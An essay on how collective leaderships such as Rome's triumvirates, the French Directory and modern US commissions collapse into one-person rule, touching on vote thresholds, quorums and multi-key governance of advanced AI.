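# Collapse of collective leadership into one-person rule

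## What collective leadership is and how one member can take it over

Under collective leadership, several people share supreme executive power and none can formally command the others. The Roman triumvirs ruled this way, as did the Directors of revolutionary France, the Soviet Politburo after Stalin and the rotating presidency of Yugoslavia. States have often chosen it because they had just had a dictator and did not want another. In the late 1970s, Deng Xiaoping pushed the Chinese Communist Party's top committee toward rule by consensus so that nobody would again rule as Mao Zedong had. In many of these cases, one member still ended up holding power alone.

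One-person rule means that one leader decides and no colleague can block or remove that leader. A prime minister may make nearly every important decision and still not rule alone, because the party can vote in somebody else next week. Personalization is the shift of power, to varying degrees, from a group or its rules to one leader.

People now ask about the collapse of collective leadership in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Several published proposals would require more than one person's consent before anyone uses such a system. The group whose consent is required is a multi-key body, and each person or government in it is a keyholder. If groups of equals tend to end up with one ruler, a group of keyholders might too.

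Most research on personalization starts from a country that already has a chief executive. Llanos, Kuehn and colleagues (2024), in *Personnel, Institutions, and Power*, define personalization as the growth of the chief executive's power over political decisions at the expense of other actors. They split power into authority, the ability to make a decision or carry it out, and oversight, the ability to monitor and punish the people who do so. A member of a collective body can lose either one first. A member who still votes on every question but can no longer find out what the police are doing has kept some authority and lost oversight. A study of collective leadership must explain how one of several equals became chief executive, but Llanos and colleagues treat a cabinet or politburo as already working under one.

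Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that the process can also stop before it reaches personalist rule, and the historical data partly support them. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that 93 of the 466 dictators in their data, which run to 2010, made no recorded move to concentrate power. Leonid Brezhnev lasted longest of the 93, at 18 years. But 91 of them averaged only 2.7 years in office, so many may have lost power before they tried to concentrate it.

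### Equality on paper and in fact

Members of a collective body who are equal in law can be very unequal in practice. Augustus, in *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, his account of his own career, wrote that he outranked everyone but that "of power I possessed no more than those who were my colleagues". In the same passage he recalls holding absolute control of affairs at the end of the civil wars and handing it back. When he wrote this, he was the sole ruler of Rome, and no colleague could have overruled him.

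Milder versions are common. On the multimember commissions that run many American federal agencies, commissioners share legal authority equally, but the chair often has more administrative duties, which affect what reaches the agenda (Bednar and Phillips, *Commission Quorums*, 2026). At the five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the chairman is by statute the principal executive officer and supervises the staff, according to *CPSC* (2025), an account of the agency by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The chairman therefore has one vote in five but directs the people who prepare the commission's work.

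### The routes

From Rome to Beijing, members have taken over collective bodies by a fairly small number of routes, often several at once:

- Choosing new members and officials: a member who picks the people for empty seats and important posts gains their votes and their obedience.
- Removing members: dismissing, arresting or killing a colleague takes away an opposing vote and frightens the rest.
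- Leaving seats empty or breaking the quorum: a member who keeps seats vacant may need fewer colleagues to agree, and a group that stays away can stop the body from acting lawfully at all.
- Controlling soldiers and police: a member whom armed men obey can arrest the others, or let them know that it could happen, whatever the vote.
- Controlling the agenda and information: a member who decides what the others discuss, what they read and which committee meets can settle most questions before anyone votes.
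- Using emergency powers: in a crisis the members let one of them act alone for a time, and that person keeps the power afterward.
- Controlling the succession: a member who chooses the next leader, or abolishes the limit on their own term, removes the moment at which colleagues could have taken power back.

Scholars sort the same moves into fewer groups. Llanos and colleagues cite Slater's 2003 work on Malaysia, which distinguished packing (appointing personal loyalists to top posts while purging rivals), rigging (changing rules to prevent competition for the leadership) and circumventing (creating new policy channels that bypass rivals). Their own categories are personnel management, institutional engineering and "power arrogation", which covers coercion, violence and bribery. They have no category for emergencies, which they treat as cover for a leader to make any of the other moves and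 present it as lawful. That analysis seems right, but emergency powers should be listed separately because the leader's own colleagues grant them.

The evidence suggests that leaders usually begin with appointments. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used eight signs of personal control, four concerning the party and government and four concerning the armed forces. Of the 287 leaders whose first military moves they break down, 228 began by promoting loyal officers, sometimes together with another step. Only seven began with a purge alone, and they lasted 3.7 years on average. Leaders who purged as a separate second step lasted about 16 years.

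That doesn't prove that patient purging keeps a leader in office. A leader has to survive for a while to make a second move, so long-lived leaders are bound to be overrepresented among those who made one. The order of the moves is the more useful finding, because the first step looks like ordinary staffing, and colleagues who wait for arrests before they worry will usually have missed it.

### Thresholds

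The number of appointments a leader needs depends on the threshold, which is how many members must agree before a decision takes effect. A body with n members and a threshold of k is usually described as k of n. Anyone who controls k votes can pass decisions, and anyone who controls n − k + 1 votes can block them, because only k − 1 other members remain. Raising the threshold by one means that passing a decision takes one more vote and blocking it takes one fewer.

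| Rule in a seven-seat body | Votes needed to act | Votes needed to block | Vacancies a leader must fill to control the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Five of seven | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Six of seven | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Unanimity | 7 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose a seven-member body decides by majority vote, one of the leader's original colleagues leaves each year, and the leader picks every replacement, who then votes as the leader wishes. After the second vacancy is filled, the leader controls three votes, and the four remaining original members can still win if they all vote together. After the third, the leader controls four votes and has a majority. If decisions must be unanimous, the leader gains full control only after the sixth vacancy is filled, giving the others twice as long to act. But unanimity also lets the leader veto any motion from the first day, including one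 to take away the power of appointment.

(The assumption that replacements stay loyal is a strong one. If a single appointee defects after the third year, the majority goes with them.)

Cryptographers have worked on the same trade-off. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but any sixth scientist can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

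Shamir used algebra instead of locks. The secret is the number at which a randomly chosen curve crosses the vertical axis, and each participant gets a different point on the curve. If k, the number of points needed to recover the secret, is two, the curve is a straight line. Two points fix the line and reveal the secret, while one point leaves every value equally possible. For larger k, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number. For robustness, Shamir recommended setting n, the total number of pieces, at 2k − 1. If k is four, there are seven pieces, so the owners can lose any three and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals three learns nothing about it. He also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyze a group.

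In one variation in the paper, a company gives its president three pieces, each vice-president two and every other executive one. If signing a check takes three pieces, the president can sign alone. The threshold protects against one-person rule only as long as the pieces are held by different people who decide independently. A leader with three obedient appointees on a seven-seat body is in much the same position as that president, since together they have four of the seven votes.

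### Quorums and empty seats

A leader can win a vote with fewer supporters when some members are absent. A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a body to act lawfully. Under the common-law rule that Bednar and Phillips describe, a majority of the members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. In a seven-seat body, four members can meet and three of them can carry a decision. The leader in the example could therefore carry decisions after the second vacancy, on any day when only one of the four original members attended.

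Vacancies matter even more, because the rules differ on whether empty seats count in setting the quorum. If four of the seven seats are vacant and the quorum is a majority of all seven, the three remaining members cannot act. If the quorum is instead a majority of the members in office, two of those three are enough, so a leader with one ally controls the body. If both colleagues then leave, the leader can act alone.

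Members of a collective leadership may refuse to expel a colleague if they foresee that further expulsions would follow. In the model in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008), expelled members lose their votes. Two of three rulers may therefore decline to expel the third, because the weaker of the two expects to be next. If members care little about the future, however, the expulsions continue until one ruler remains.

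Recent cases at American agencies show how both ways of counting work in practice. These agencies don't hold supreme power, and the president emptied many of the seats from outside, so the cases illustrate the effect of the counting rules rather than how an ambitious member takes over. Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025, and give removal as the immediate cause in eight. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employees' disputes with their agencies, fell to one member in March 2025 and could not decide cases. The National Credit Union Administration also fell to one member after removals, but it continued to operate after issuing a statement that interpreted its statute as allowing a single member to be a quorum.

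The CPSC also came under one member's control, but less directly. In May 2025 President Trump removed three of its five commissioners, as Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* recounts. Under the agency's statute, the remaining two could form a quorum for up to six months. On August 22, 2025, as one of them, Douglas Dziak, was leaving, he and the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, voted to delegate virtually all the commission's authority to the chairman. According to Arnold & Porter, this allowed the chairman to issue final rules, and both to begin a case to force a recall and to make the final decision in it. The delegation was to last until the commission had a quorum again. If another commissioner took office before then, the chairman would need that person's agreement.

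Feldman sat alone for almost exactly a year. Karen Sessions took office on August 19, 2026, and Brien Lorenze on September 8, which restored the quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Lorenze had been the agency's executive director since March 2025, working on the staff that the chairman supervises. He is a fair example of a subordinate who becomes a formally equal colleague, although the president, not Feldman, nominated him.

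A quorum rule gives weak protection if the members still in office can rewrite it. Bednar and Phillips surveyed 76 commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rule in their founding statutes, and that commissions tended to fill the gap with rules that let them keep working through vacancies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five seats, adopted such a rule in 2005. Under that rule, as Kelley Drye's *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?* explains, a quorum is a majority of the members in office who are not recused, so one commissioner is enough if the others have left or are recused.

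Removing commissioners has since become easier. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the precedent that had restricted the president's power to fire them at will, as Keller and Heckman's *Supreme Court Rules FTC Commissioner Can Be Fired* reports. A bill that followed a month later would require the FTC to have three serving commissioners before it could make or rescind general policy, according to the Office of Senator Curtis' *Federal Trade Commission Governance Reform Act* (2026). The requirement would not apply to individual enforcement cases, and the bill would take effect on January 20, 2029.

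## Rome's two triumvirates, 60–23 BC

The Roman Republic tried to prevent one-person rule by sharing its highest office and keeping terms short. Every year the citizens elected two consuls, who led armies and presided over the state, and each could veto the other's acts. Frolov (2024) notes in *The Triumvirate rei publicae constituendae* that Cicero and Livy thought consuls had powers as wide as the old kings' but held them only for a limited time. In an emergency a consul could name a dictator, who had to step down within six months.

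These rules worked best inside the city. A general abroad kept his command until a successor arrived, and by the first century BC some commands lasted for years. Soldiers depended on their general more than on the Senate for the land and money they expected at discharge. In 88 BC the consul Sulla marched an army on Rome, and six years later he became dictator with no fixed term, though he eventually resigned. After that, a consul's veto worked only if his colleague was reluctant to use force.

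### The pact of 60 BC

In 60 BC three politicians who each wanted something from the state agreed to work together. Pompey had returned from his eastern wars with great prestige and thousands of veterans, but the Senate would not ratify the arrangements he had made there. Crassus was one of the richest men in Rome and had ties to companies that had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia. Caesar was popular and wanted to be consul, which would let him pass the laws the other two needed. Appian writes in *Civil Wars*, a Greek history of the second century AD, that Pompey swore to support Caesar's candidacy and that Caesar then reconciled Crassus with Pompey. Suetonius writes in *The Twelve Caesars* that the three agreed to allow nothing in public affairs that any of them disliked.

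So each man had a veto, but it had no basis in law. In *M. Lepidus and the Second Triumvirate*, Badian (1991) complains that the pact's usual name, the First Triumvirate, is misleading because the three men held no joint office and got their way through prestige and some violence.

The paired consulship failed almost at once. When Caesar became consul in 59, his colleague Bibulus tried to block his land bill. A crowd drove Bibulus from the Forum, and he spent the rest of the year at home. Suetonius reports that people jokingly dated documents to the consulship of "Julius and Caesar". Caesar then rewarded his partners. He had Pompey's eastern arrangements ratified, secured land for Pompey's veterans, and let the tax companies off a third of what they owed. Caesar received Gaul for five years, with four legions.

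That left Crassus without an army. In 56 the three renewed the pact at Luca, in northern Italy. They agreed that Pompey and Crassus would be consuls again and that Caesar would keep Gaul for five more years. After their consulship Pompey took Spain, which he governed through deputies, and Crassus took Syria. Crassus attacked the Parthian empire from there and died during the campaign in 53.

While Crassus lived, anyone who attacked one partner risked facing the other two. Formal models give related reasons why three partners can be more stable than two. Crassus's death did not make war inevitable, and four years passed before it came. In 50 the tribune Curio proposed that Caesar and Pompey both give up their armies, and by Appian's count 370 senators voted in favor and 22 against. The presiding consul dismissed the meeting, and the vote had no effect. The following January the Senate voted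 that Caesar alone must disband his army. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written in the early third century AD, only two senators opposed this. Two tribunes, one of them Mark Antony, vetoed the decision, and Caesar invaded Italy. He won the civil war and became dictator for life, and in March 44 a group of senators stabbed him to death.

### The triumvirate of 43 BC

Pina Polo (2020) writes in *The Triumviral Period* that the assassins seem to have assumed Caesar's death would be enough to restore the old Republic. Antony, then consul, had the dictatorship abolished, but within two years three men held a dictator's powers in Rome.

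They were Antony, Lepidus, who had been Caesar's deputy, and Caesar's adopted son, then aged twenty. Modern historians call the son Octavian until 27 BC, when he took the name Augustus. In the autumn of 43 they met on a small river island in northern Italy, with their armies close by. Dio writes that they first searched one another for daggers. They talked for two days and created a new office for themselves, with a five-year term and the task of setting the state in order. Appian thinks they avoided the title of dictator because of Antony's law. The terms he reports divided the provinces and armies like this:

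| Member | Provinces | Legions | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antony | Most of Gaul | 20 | War against Caesar's assassins |
| Octavian | Africa, Sardinia, Sicily | 20 | War against Caesar's assassins |
| Lepidus | Spain and southern Gaul | 3 | Consul for 42, guarding Rome |

Lepidus had started with ten legions and gave seven to Antony and Octavian, bringing them up to twenty each. He remained their equal in law, but he would be at home while they won the war, and the legions he had given them made them strong enough to do without him.

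The three then entered Rome on successive days, each with a legion and a bodyguard. On November 27, 43 BC, a tribune named Titius proposed a law, the lex Titia, creating their office. The assembly was surrounded by soldiers and passed it without the usual interval for discussion. Appian describes the triumvirs' power as equal to the consuls', but it was greater. They could make binding decisions without consulting the Senate or the people, and they chose the consuls and other magistrates for years in advance. Badian calls the office "a triple dictatorship, modelled on Sulla's".

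They also copied Sulla's proscriptions, published lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward. Killers who brought a head to the triumvirs received money, and slaves also received their freedom. Anyone who hid a fugitive faced the same penalty as the fugitive. Before publishing any names, the triumvirs sent men to kill twelve or seventeen leading opponents, including Cicero. The consul Pedius, who did not know what was planned, tried to calm the city by announcing that only those seventeen were condemned. After the law passed, the triumvirs listed 130 more names, and then another 150. With the first seventeen, that makes 297, close to the total of about 300 senators that Appian gives. He also counts some 2,000 knights, members of the wealthy class below the senators.

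Money was one motive for the proscriptions, because the assassins held the rich eastern provinces and the triumvirs could not pay their troops. The triumvirs also wanted to leave no enemies behind in Italy during the war. They traded victims, each giving up relatives or friends whom a colleague wanted dead. Suetonius reports that Octavian argued against the proscriptions at first and then carried them out more harshly than either colleague. The purge probably also weakened the triumvirs' ability to restrain one another, since it killed many people who could have mediated between them or sided with the weakest.

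### How Lepidus lost his army

Antony and Octavian defeated the assassins at Philippi, in northern Greece, in 42. Lepidus had no part in the victory, and they divided the provinces again without him, accusing him of negotiating with Sextus Pompey. Sextus was Pompey's son and held Sicily with a large fleet. Dio remarks on how hard it is for three men, or even two, to agree. In 40 Octavian let Lepidus have Africa, perhaps as a counterweight to Antony, and a year later he and Antony were apparently willing to offer Lepidus's place to Sextus.

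Badian suspects that Lepidus had legally ceased to be a triumvir by 37, though Lepidus went on using the title. The first five-year term had run out, and Antony and Octavian met at Tarentum, in southern Italy, to renew it. Both Appian and Dio write that the two men granted the extension to themselves, and neither mentions Lepidus. An official list carved some years later includes him under 37, but Badian discounts it as tidied up for posterity. That seems reasonable, since the list also leaves out his removal.

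In 36 BC Octavian summoned Lepidus to help attack Sextus in Sicily and treated him as a subordinate. After Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed the enemy fleet, eight of Sextus's legions offered to surrender at Messana. Agrippa wanted to wait for Octavian, but Lepidus accepted the surrender himself and let the defeated soldiers join his own in looting the city. He now had twenty-two legions and claimed Sicily.

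Appian describes how Lepidus lost his army to Octavian. The soldiers did not want another civil war and thought Lepidus lazy, and his own men resented sharing the loot. Octavian sent agents into the camp, who had most success with Sextus's former troops, who feared their surrender terms would be worthless unless Octavian confirmed them. Octavian then rode up with cavalry and entered the camp with a few companions. Lepidus's guards drove him out, and a weapon struck his breastplate, but units had already begun to join him. Lepidus sent others to stop them, and those deserted too. Lepidus grabbed a standard but let go when its bearer threatened to kill him. In Dio's version, Octavian returned with his whole army and besieged the camp, and the men slipped away in groups, so the desertion may have been less spontaneous than Appian suggests.

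Octavian removed Lepidus without a vote of the Senate or people and without consulting Antony. He sent Lepidus into private life but let him remain chief priest. Octavian now had forty-five legions. Antony did not object at the time, and later complained mainly that he had not received half of Lepidus's army and territory.

### When the triumvirs' powers ran out

The triumvirs had already ignored their legal end date once. Their first term expired at the end of 38, and they did not renew it until the middle of 37 at the earliest. They had no legal authority in the months between, but as Benario (1975) points out in *Octavian's Status in 32 B.C.*, they controlled all the armies, so nobody could challenge them.

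Historians still disagree about when the second term ended. It ended on December 31, 33 if the renewal was backdated to the start of 37, but probably lasted through 32 if the renewal began after the meeting at Tarentum. Benario defends the earlier date, chiefly because Augustus wrote in the *Deeds* (*Res Gestae*) that he was a triumvir "for ten years in succession", and people who remembered those years could have exposed a lie. Appian's history of the Illyrian wars points to the later date, since he writes that two years of the term remained at the start of 33. Badian also thinks the end of 32 is more likely. He notes that Augustus's phrase ignores the gap in 37, so it is weak evidence for exact dates.

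Frederik Vervaet and Carsten Lange argue instead that the office did not lapse on any date and that a triumvir kept it until he abdicated. Vervaet places Octavian's abdication in 27. Frolov replies that a fixed term would then have meant nothing, and that Caesar would have had no reason to make himself dictator for life if he could have stayed on after his term. According to an ancient summary of Livy's lost account, Antony refused to lay down his command after the triumvirs' term was over, which suggests that Romans distinguished the command from the term. Frolov concludes that Antony and Octavian kept their armies and provinces as governors waiting for successors, who never came. His explanation fits the evidence best, and it means that when the term ended Octavian lost very little except a title he no longer wanted.

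### The break with Antony

After Lepidus fell, Octavian and Antony each said he would resign if the other did. Octavian promised in 36 to step down once Antony returned from his war against the Parthians, and Antony later made similar offers. Neither disarmed first, which left them in the same deadlock that Curio's motion had failed to break between Caesar and Pompey in 50.

Both consuls of 32 supported Antony, and one of them, Sosius, proposed a motion against Octavian in the Senate, but a tribune vetoed it. Kearsley, in *Octavian in the Year 32 BC*, thinks the motion was probably meant to end Octavian's command and that Octavian had arranged the veto. Octavian, whose legions were in Italy, then came to the Senate and sat between the two consuls, who soon fled to Antony. Octavian obtained Antony's will and read out the passage asking for burial in Alexandria beside Cleopatra, the queen of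 Egypt. The Senate stripped Antony of his command and of the consulship he was due to hold in 31, but it declared war only on Cleopatra, which let Octavian fight his last colleague without declaring a civil war, something Romans hated.

Octavian's fleet won at Actium, off western Greece, on September 2, 31 BC. Dio did not usually record exact days, but he recorded this one because Octavian then "for the first time held all the power alone". Antony and Cleopatra killed themselves in Egypt the following year.

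### The settlements of 27 and 23 BC

Octavian gave up the triumvirate and did not revive the dictatorship. In 28 BC he cancelled the triumvirs' decrees, "feeling his power secure", as Tacitus put it (translated in Macquarie University's *Augustan Notes Key Passages and a Timeline*). A gold coin of that year bore the claim that he had restored the Roman people's laws and rights. In January 27 he offered to hand the state back. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and a large group of provinces to govern. He returned the peaceful ones to the Senate and kept those that needed troops. Dio believed his real purpose was to leave the senators without soldiers.

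Augustus was also consul every year, which took one of the two posts that ambitious senators wanted. In 23 he resigned the consulship and chose as his replacement a man who openly honored the memory of Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins. In exchange, Dio reports, the Senate gave him the powers of a tribune for life, including the right to put one matter before the Senate at every meeting. It also made him a proconsul, or provincial governor, for life, with authority above that of every other governor. Nearly everything known about this last grant comes from one sentence in Dio, so its exact legal form is uncertain.

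The settlement separated powers from the offices they had belonged to. Tribunes still took office every year, but Augustus had their veto without being one of them and with no fixed term. The two consuls still presided but did not command the main armies, so a senator could hold Rome's highest office and still be unable to block Augustus. Dio calls the result "strictly speaking, a monarchy", and adds that the term would still apply when two or three men later shared the position.

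Augustus even kept the custom of having a colleague. He refused a post as overseer of laws and morals because he would have held it alone, and he wrote that he asked the Senate five times for a colleague in the tribunes' power. He therefore had a colleague in that power only when he wanted one. Suetonius reports that he twice considered restoring the Republic, once just after Antony's defeat and once during a long illness. Both times he decided that he would not be safe as a private citizen and that it would be reckless to leave the state to several people.

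## From the French Directory to Bonaparte, 1795–1804

In 1795 France entrusted the state to several people, which Augustus had thought reckless. The country had just come out of the Terror, when a twelve-member wartime body, the Committee of Public Safety, ran the government and thousands of people were guillotined. Maximilien Robespierre held no higher title than the committee's other members but came to dominate them, until his fellow deputies had him arrested and executed in July 1794. The deputies then needed an executive that could fight much of Europe but that no one person could dominate.

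The Constitution of the Year III, dated by the revolutionary calendar, placed executive power in five Directors, known together as the Directory. According to the introduction to CHNM's *Constitution of the Year III (1795)*, an English translation of the main articles, the drafters divided power this way to limit what any one person or faction could do with it. The calendar's months also gave the coups of the period their names.

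### The rules for the five Directors

The lower chamber of the legislature, the Council of Five Hundred, nominated ten candidates by secret ballot for each seat on the Directory, and the upper chamber, the 250-member Council of Elders, chose from that list. In the first election, the Elders chose five Directors from a list of 50 on November 1, 1795, as Archontology's *France* records. The Five Hundred had filled most of the list with obscure names, so the Elders had little choice but to take the men the lower chamber wanted.

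One Director left each year, and for the first four years a lottery decided which. A departing Director could not return for five years. The chair passed to another member every three months, and only the member holding it could sign for the Directory and keep its seal. Three members made a quorum. The Directors appointed the generals in chief, but no Director could command troops while in office or for two years afterward.

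These rules prevented any one of the five Directors from taking over. Paul Barras was a Director from the first days almost to the last and never came close to ruling alone. The rules did much less to settle quarrels between the Directors and the legislature. Voters replaced a third of the councils every spring, but the councils could normally replace only one Director a year. The Directors could not veto laws or dissolve the councils, and the councils could remove a Director only by putting him on trial. Amending the constitution took about nine years.

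### Three purges, 1797–1799

The elections of 1797 gave moderates and royalists a majority in the councils. The councils filled that year's vacancy in the Directory with François Barthélemy, who joined Lazare Carnot in opposing the other three Directors. The next Director to retire would be chosen by lot from the four remaining original members, three of whom belonged to the Directory's majority. The councils therefore had a three-in-four chance of a vacancy that could give them control of the Directory in 1798.

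Three of the five Directors decided to use the army against the other two, Carnot and Barthélemy, and against their opponents in the councils. The Directors could not command troops, but Napoleon Bonaparte, whose victories in Italy had made him famous, sent them one of his generals, Pierre Augereau. On 18 Fructidor (September 4, 1797) Augereau's soldiers occupied the councils' halls. Carnot escaped, and the government deported Barthélemy to Guiana. The winners annulled the elections in about half the country and removed well over a hundred deputies. Since three Directors made a quorum, the Directory could go on meeting, and the purged councils soon filled the two empty seats. The coup showed anyone planning another that soldiers would act against elected deputies, and Bonaparte now knew that the Directors had needed his help.

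In 1798 many Jacobins, or radical republicans, won seats. This time the Directors used a law instead of soldiers. On 22 Floréal (May 11), they got the councils to annul the election of more than a hundred new deputies who had not yet taken their seats. This set a precedent for a majority to remove elected opponents by ordinary legislation.

A year later, after a run of military defeats, the councils turned on the Directors. The constitution barred legislators from becoming Directors until a year after they left the legislature, and the councils discovered that Jean-Baptiste Treilhard had become one a few days too early. They declared his election void, though he had already served for thirteen months, and then threatened two of his colleagues with prosecution until both resigned, on 30 Prairial (June 18, 1799). CHNM's *Directory* describes the first two episodes as coups by the Directors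 and the third as the legislature's purge of them. Emmanuel Sieyès, who had joined the Directory a few weeks before, could see that threats would make a Director resign and that such a resignation was legal.

### Brumaire: an attack on the quorum

Sieyès wanted a new constitution and was unwilling to wait nine years for it. His one reliable ally among the Directors was Roger Ducos; the other three were Barras, Louis Gohier and Jean-François Moulin. With two votes out of five, Sieyès could not take over the Directory as the majority had done in 1797, but he could stop it from functioning. If he and Ducos resigned and one more Director followed, the remaining two could not lawfully meet.

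He also needed a general, and Bonaparte had just come back from Egypt. Bonaparte was 30, and a Director had to be at least 40, so he could not lawfully join the Directory for another ten years.

Early on 18 Brumaire (November 9, 1799) the Elders met to hear warnings of a conspiracy. They used their constitutional power to move the legislature out of Paris, ordering both councils to the palace of Saint-Cloud and banning all debate until noon the next day. The same decree put the troops in and around Paris under Bonaparte, although the power to appoint commanders belonged to the Directors. Lombard de Langres's *Le dix-huit Brumaire*, published within months of the coup, includes the minutes of both councils. They record complaints from several Elders on 19 Brumaire that they had received no summons to the early meeting. One of them lived in the same house as a colleague whose summons had arrived.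 A member of the committee responsible insisted that it had sent one to everybody.

Sieyès and Ducos resigned. Gohier and Moulin waited for Barras, who would have given them a quorum, but he did not come. Bonaparte's allies had pressed Barras to retire, and he sent the Elders a letter saying he was happy to become an ordinary citizen again. Gohier and Moulin refused to resign, and General Moreau held them under guard, according to Napoleon-Empire's *18 Brumaire Year VIII (November 9, 1799)*.

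The next day the Directory's secretary-general wrote to the Elders that he could not accept the laws they had sent him because there was no longer a Directory. He said that four Directors had resigned and one was under guard, and Bonaparte repeated this to the Elders. Only three had resigned, but that was enough to leave the Directory without a quorum.

Under the constitution, the councils could fill an empty seat within ten days. One new Director would have made three with Gohier and Moulin, if Moreau had released them. According to the minutes, the Five Hundred were arguing about whether to draw up the list of candidates at once or at eight that evening when Bonaparte walked into the hall. The plotters therefore had to stop the councils from replacing the other Directors, as well as keep Gohier and Moulin under guard in Paris.

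Bonaparte had already addressed the Elders, complaining that people were comparing him to Caesar. The Five Hundred received him with shouts of "Down with the dictator" and calls to declare him an outlaw, and grenadiers hurried him out. The minutes describe deputies attacking him with pistols and daggers, but his brother Lucien signed them as president of the council, and historians generally doubt that there were daggers. Lucien took off his robe of office and left with an escort of soldiers. Grenadiers then marched into the hall and drove the deputies out.

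Some of the Five Hundred came back at nine that evening. The minutes record them as a majority, though historians usually put the number far lower. These deputies resolved that the Directory no longer existed and expelled 61 colleagues by name. They also appointed Sieyès, Ducos and Bonaparte as consuls, to serve as a temporary executive. One of the Elders asked his chamber to hear the expelled deputies before voting on the resolution, but the Elders approved it without hearing them.

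### Article 42

The resolution gave the three consuls equal rank and the Directory's full powers, to be held jointly. This arrangement lasted about five weeks. Sieyès proposed a constitution with a largely ceremonial head of state, but Bonaparte refused the role. The *Constitution du 22 Frimaire An VIII*, dated December 13, 1799, instead named Bonaparte First Consul for ten years, with Jean-Jacques Cambacérès and Charles-François Lebrun as second and third consuls.

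Under Article 41, the First Consul alone appointed and dismissed ministers, ambassadors, military officers and local officials. Article 42 gave the other two consuls a "consultative voice" in the remaining acts of government. They signed a register to record their presence, and they could write down their opinions, "after which, the decision of the First Consul suffices".

A signature under Article 42 therefore proved only that a consul had been present, though anyone who saw three names in the register might have assumed the decision was joint. The Directors had kept a similar register, in which any of them could enter a reasoned opinion, but a Director who recorded a dissent had also voted. The drafters of 1799 kept the register but gave only Bonaparte a vote among the three consuls, so his decision alone was formally enough.

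The other checks on Bonaparte were weak. Every act of government needed a minister's signature to take effect, but he could dismiss any minister who refused to sign. The Senate could annul unconstitutional acts, and Bonaparte had no part in choosing its first members. Sieyès and Ducos, together with the second and third consuls, named a majority of them, and that majority chose the rest. Sieyès may well have thought this gave him a real counterweight to Bonaparte.

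The Senate had the power to annul measures, but Crook (2014), in *The First European Elections?*, notes that it was so compliant that Napoleon could use this power to enact them. He changed the constitution through the Senate and bypassed the two chambers that normally handled legislation. Velley, in *Une constitution trop « vivante » ?*, likewise describes how the constitution was first revised and then twisted through the Senate.

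### The votes of 1800, 1802 and 1804

Bonaparte also asked the public to approve each increase in his power. Voters wrote yes or no beside their names in open registers, so officials and neighbors could see how they had voted.

| Year | What voters approved | Official yes | Official no | What historians have found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | The new constitution, which named the three consuls | 3,011,007 | 1,562 | About 1.6 million people voted yes |
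| 1802 | Bonaparte as consul for life | About 3.6 million | About 8,000 | The count was broadly genuine |
| 1804 | A hereditary imperial title | About 3.5 million | About 2,600 | Officials inflated the army and navy vote |

Lucien Bonaparte had become interior minister, and his ministry nearly doubled the count of yes votes in the first plebiscite. France had about seven million eligible voters, so the real yes vote was under a quarter of the electorate and the published one over two-fifths. The constitution had taken effect in December 1799, weeks before the government announced the result, so a vote against it could not have kept Bonaparte out of office.

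By 1802 Bonaparte had less need to cheat. He had made peace with Austria and Britain, ended a long revolt in western France and reached an agreement with the Catholic Church, the Concordat. Rabnett traces his popular support to his military record, the Concordat and a large propaganda campaign. The Senate had offered him only another ten years as First Consul. He replied that he would consult the people, and his government asked them about a lifetime appointment instead. After the vote he also gained the right to nominate his successor, and senators had to fill certain vacancies by choosing from three candidates he had selected, as Crook explains. The Senate still formally elected the consuls, but he now had a large say in its membership.

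In May 1804 the Senate declared Napoleon emperor, and the public then voted only on whether the title should be hereditary in his family. The best-known opponent was Carnot, the former Director, who had returned to politics and spoke against the empire in one of the legislative chambers. *Napoleon and the Foundation of the Empire* (2010) argues that much of the political elite and the public wanted a monarchy of some kind, and that Napoleon accepted the hereditary principle reluctantly. This disputes the usual view that personal ambition explains the change.

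The support was probably real, but some of the evidence for it came from people who could not easily refuse. The same article cites an officer who felt obliged to sign a petition for the empire and a general who remembered a "sad and gloomy silence" when his troops swore the oath. It also cites a letter showing that Napoleon ordered a detailed report on army opinion that April, before the Senate acted.

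### Why shared rule failed

The men who overthrew the Directory blamed its design. On the night of the coup, in the minutes that Lombard de Langres printed, the deputy Boulay de la Meurthe argued that Directors facing a hostile legislature could defend themselves only by insurrection. Another deputy, Cabanis, complained that annual elections kept the country in a fever for at least six months of the year. They were justifying a coup, but they had a point, because neither side had a quick lawful way out of the deadlocks of 1797 and 1799. But the Directory's design does not explain why one man ended up in charge, since for four years it had kept any Director from dominating the others. The design of the new constitution explains much better what happened after December 1799, because Article 42 gave the other consuls no way to stop Bonaparte.

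The man who took power was a general because of the war. Directors could not command troops, so any faction that wanted to use force had to find a commander, and years of fighting had produced several popular ones. But the military emergency was easing by the time of the coup. The Elders' business at Saint-Cloud that day included a resolution thanking the Army of the Rhine for new victories. The purges of 1798 and 1799 also had not depended on a general.

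The earlier breaches probably mattered most, because they left few people willing to defend the constitution. When an Elder interrupted Bonaparte to ask about it, he told the Elders that they had destroyed it themselves, and named Fructidor, Floréal and Prairial. This was partly an excuse, since he had helped with the Fructidor breach. It also understated the constitution's remaining support, because the Five Hundred had spent part of that afternoon swearing loyalty to it one by one.

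Still, the purges had weakened the case for repairing the Directory. One Elder proposed electing new Directors immediately. Another replied that the Elders must not bring back a body that had torn 150 of their colleagues from their seats and then shut out deputies the people had elected. The Elders went into closed session without voting on the proposal, and about half an hour later a deputy arrived and told them that soldiers had broken up the Five Hundred.

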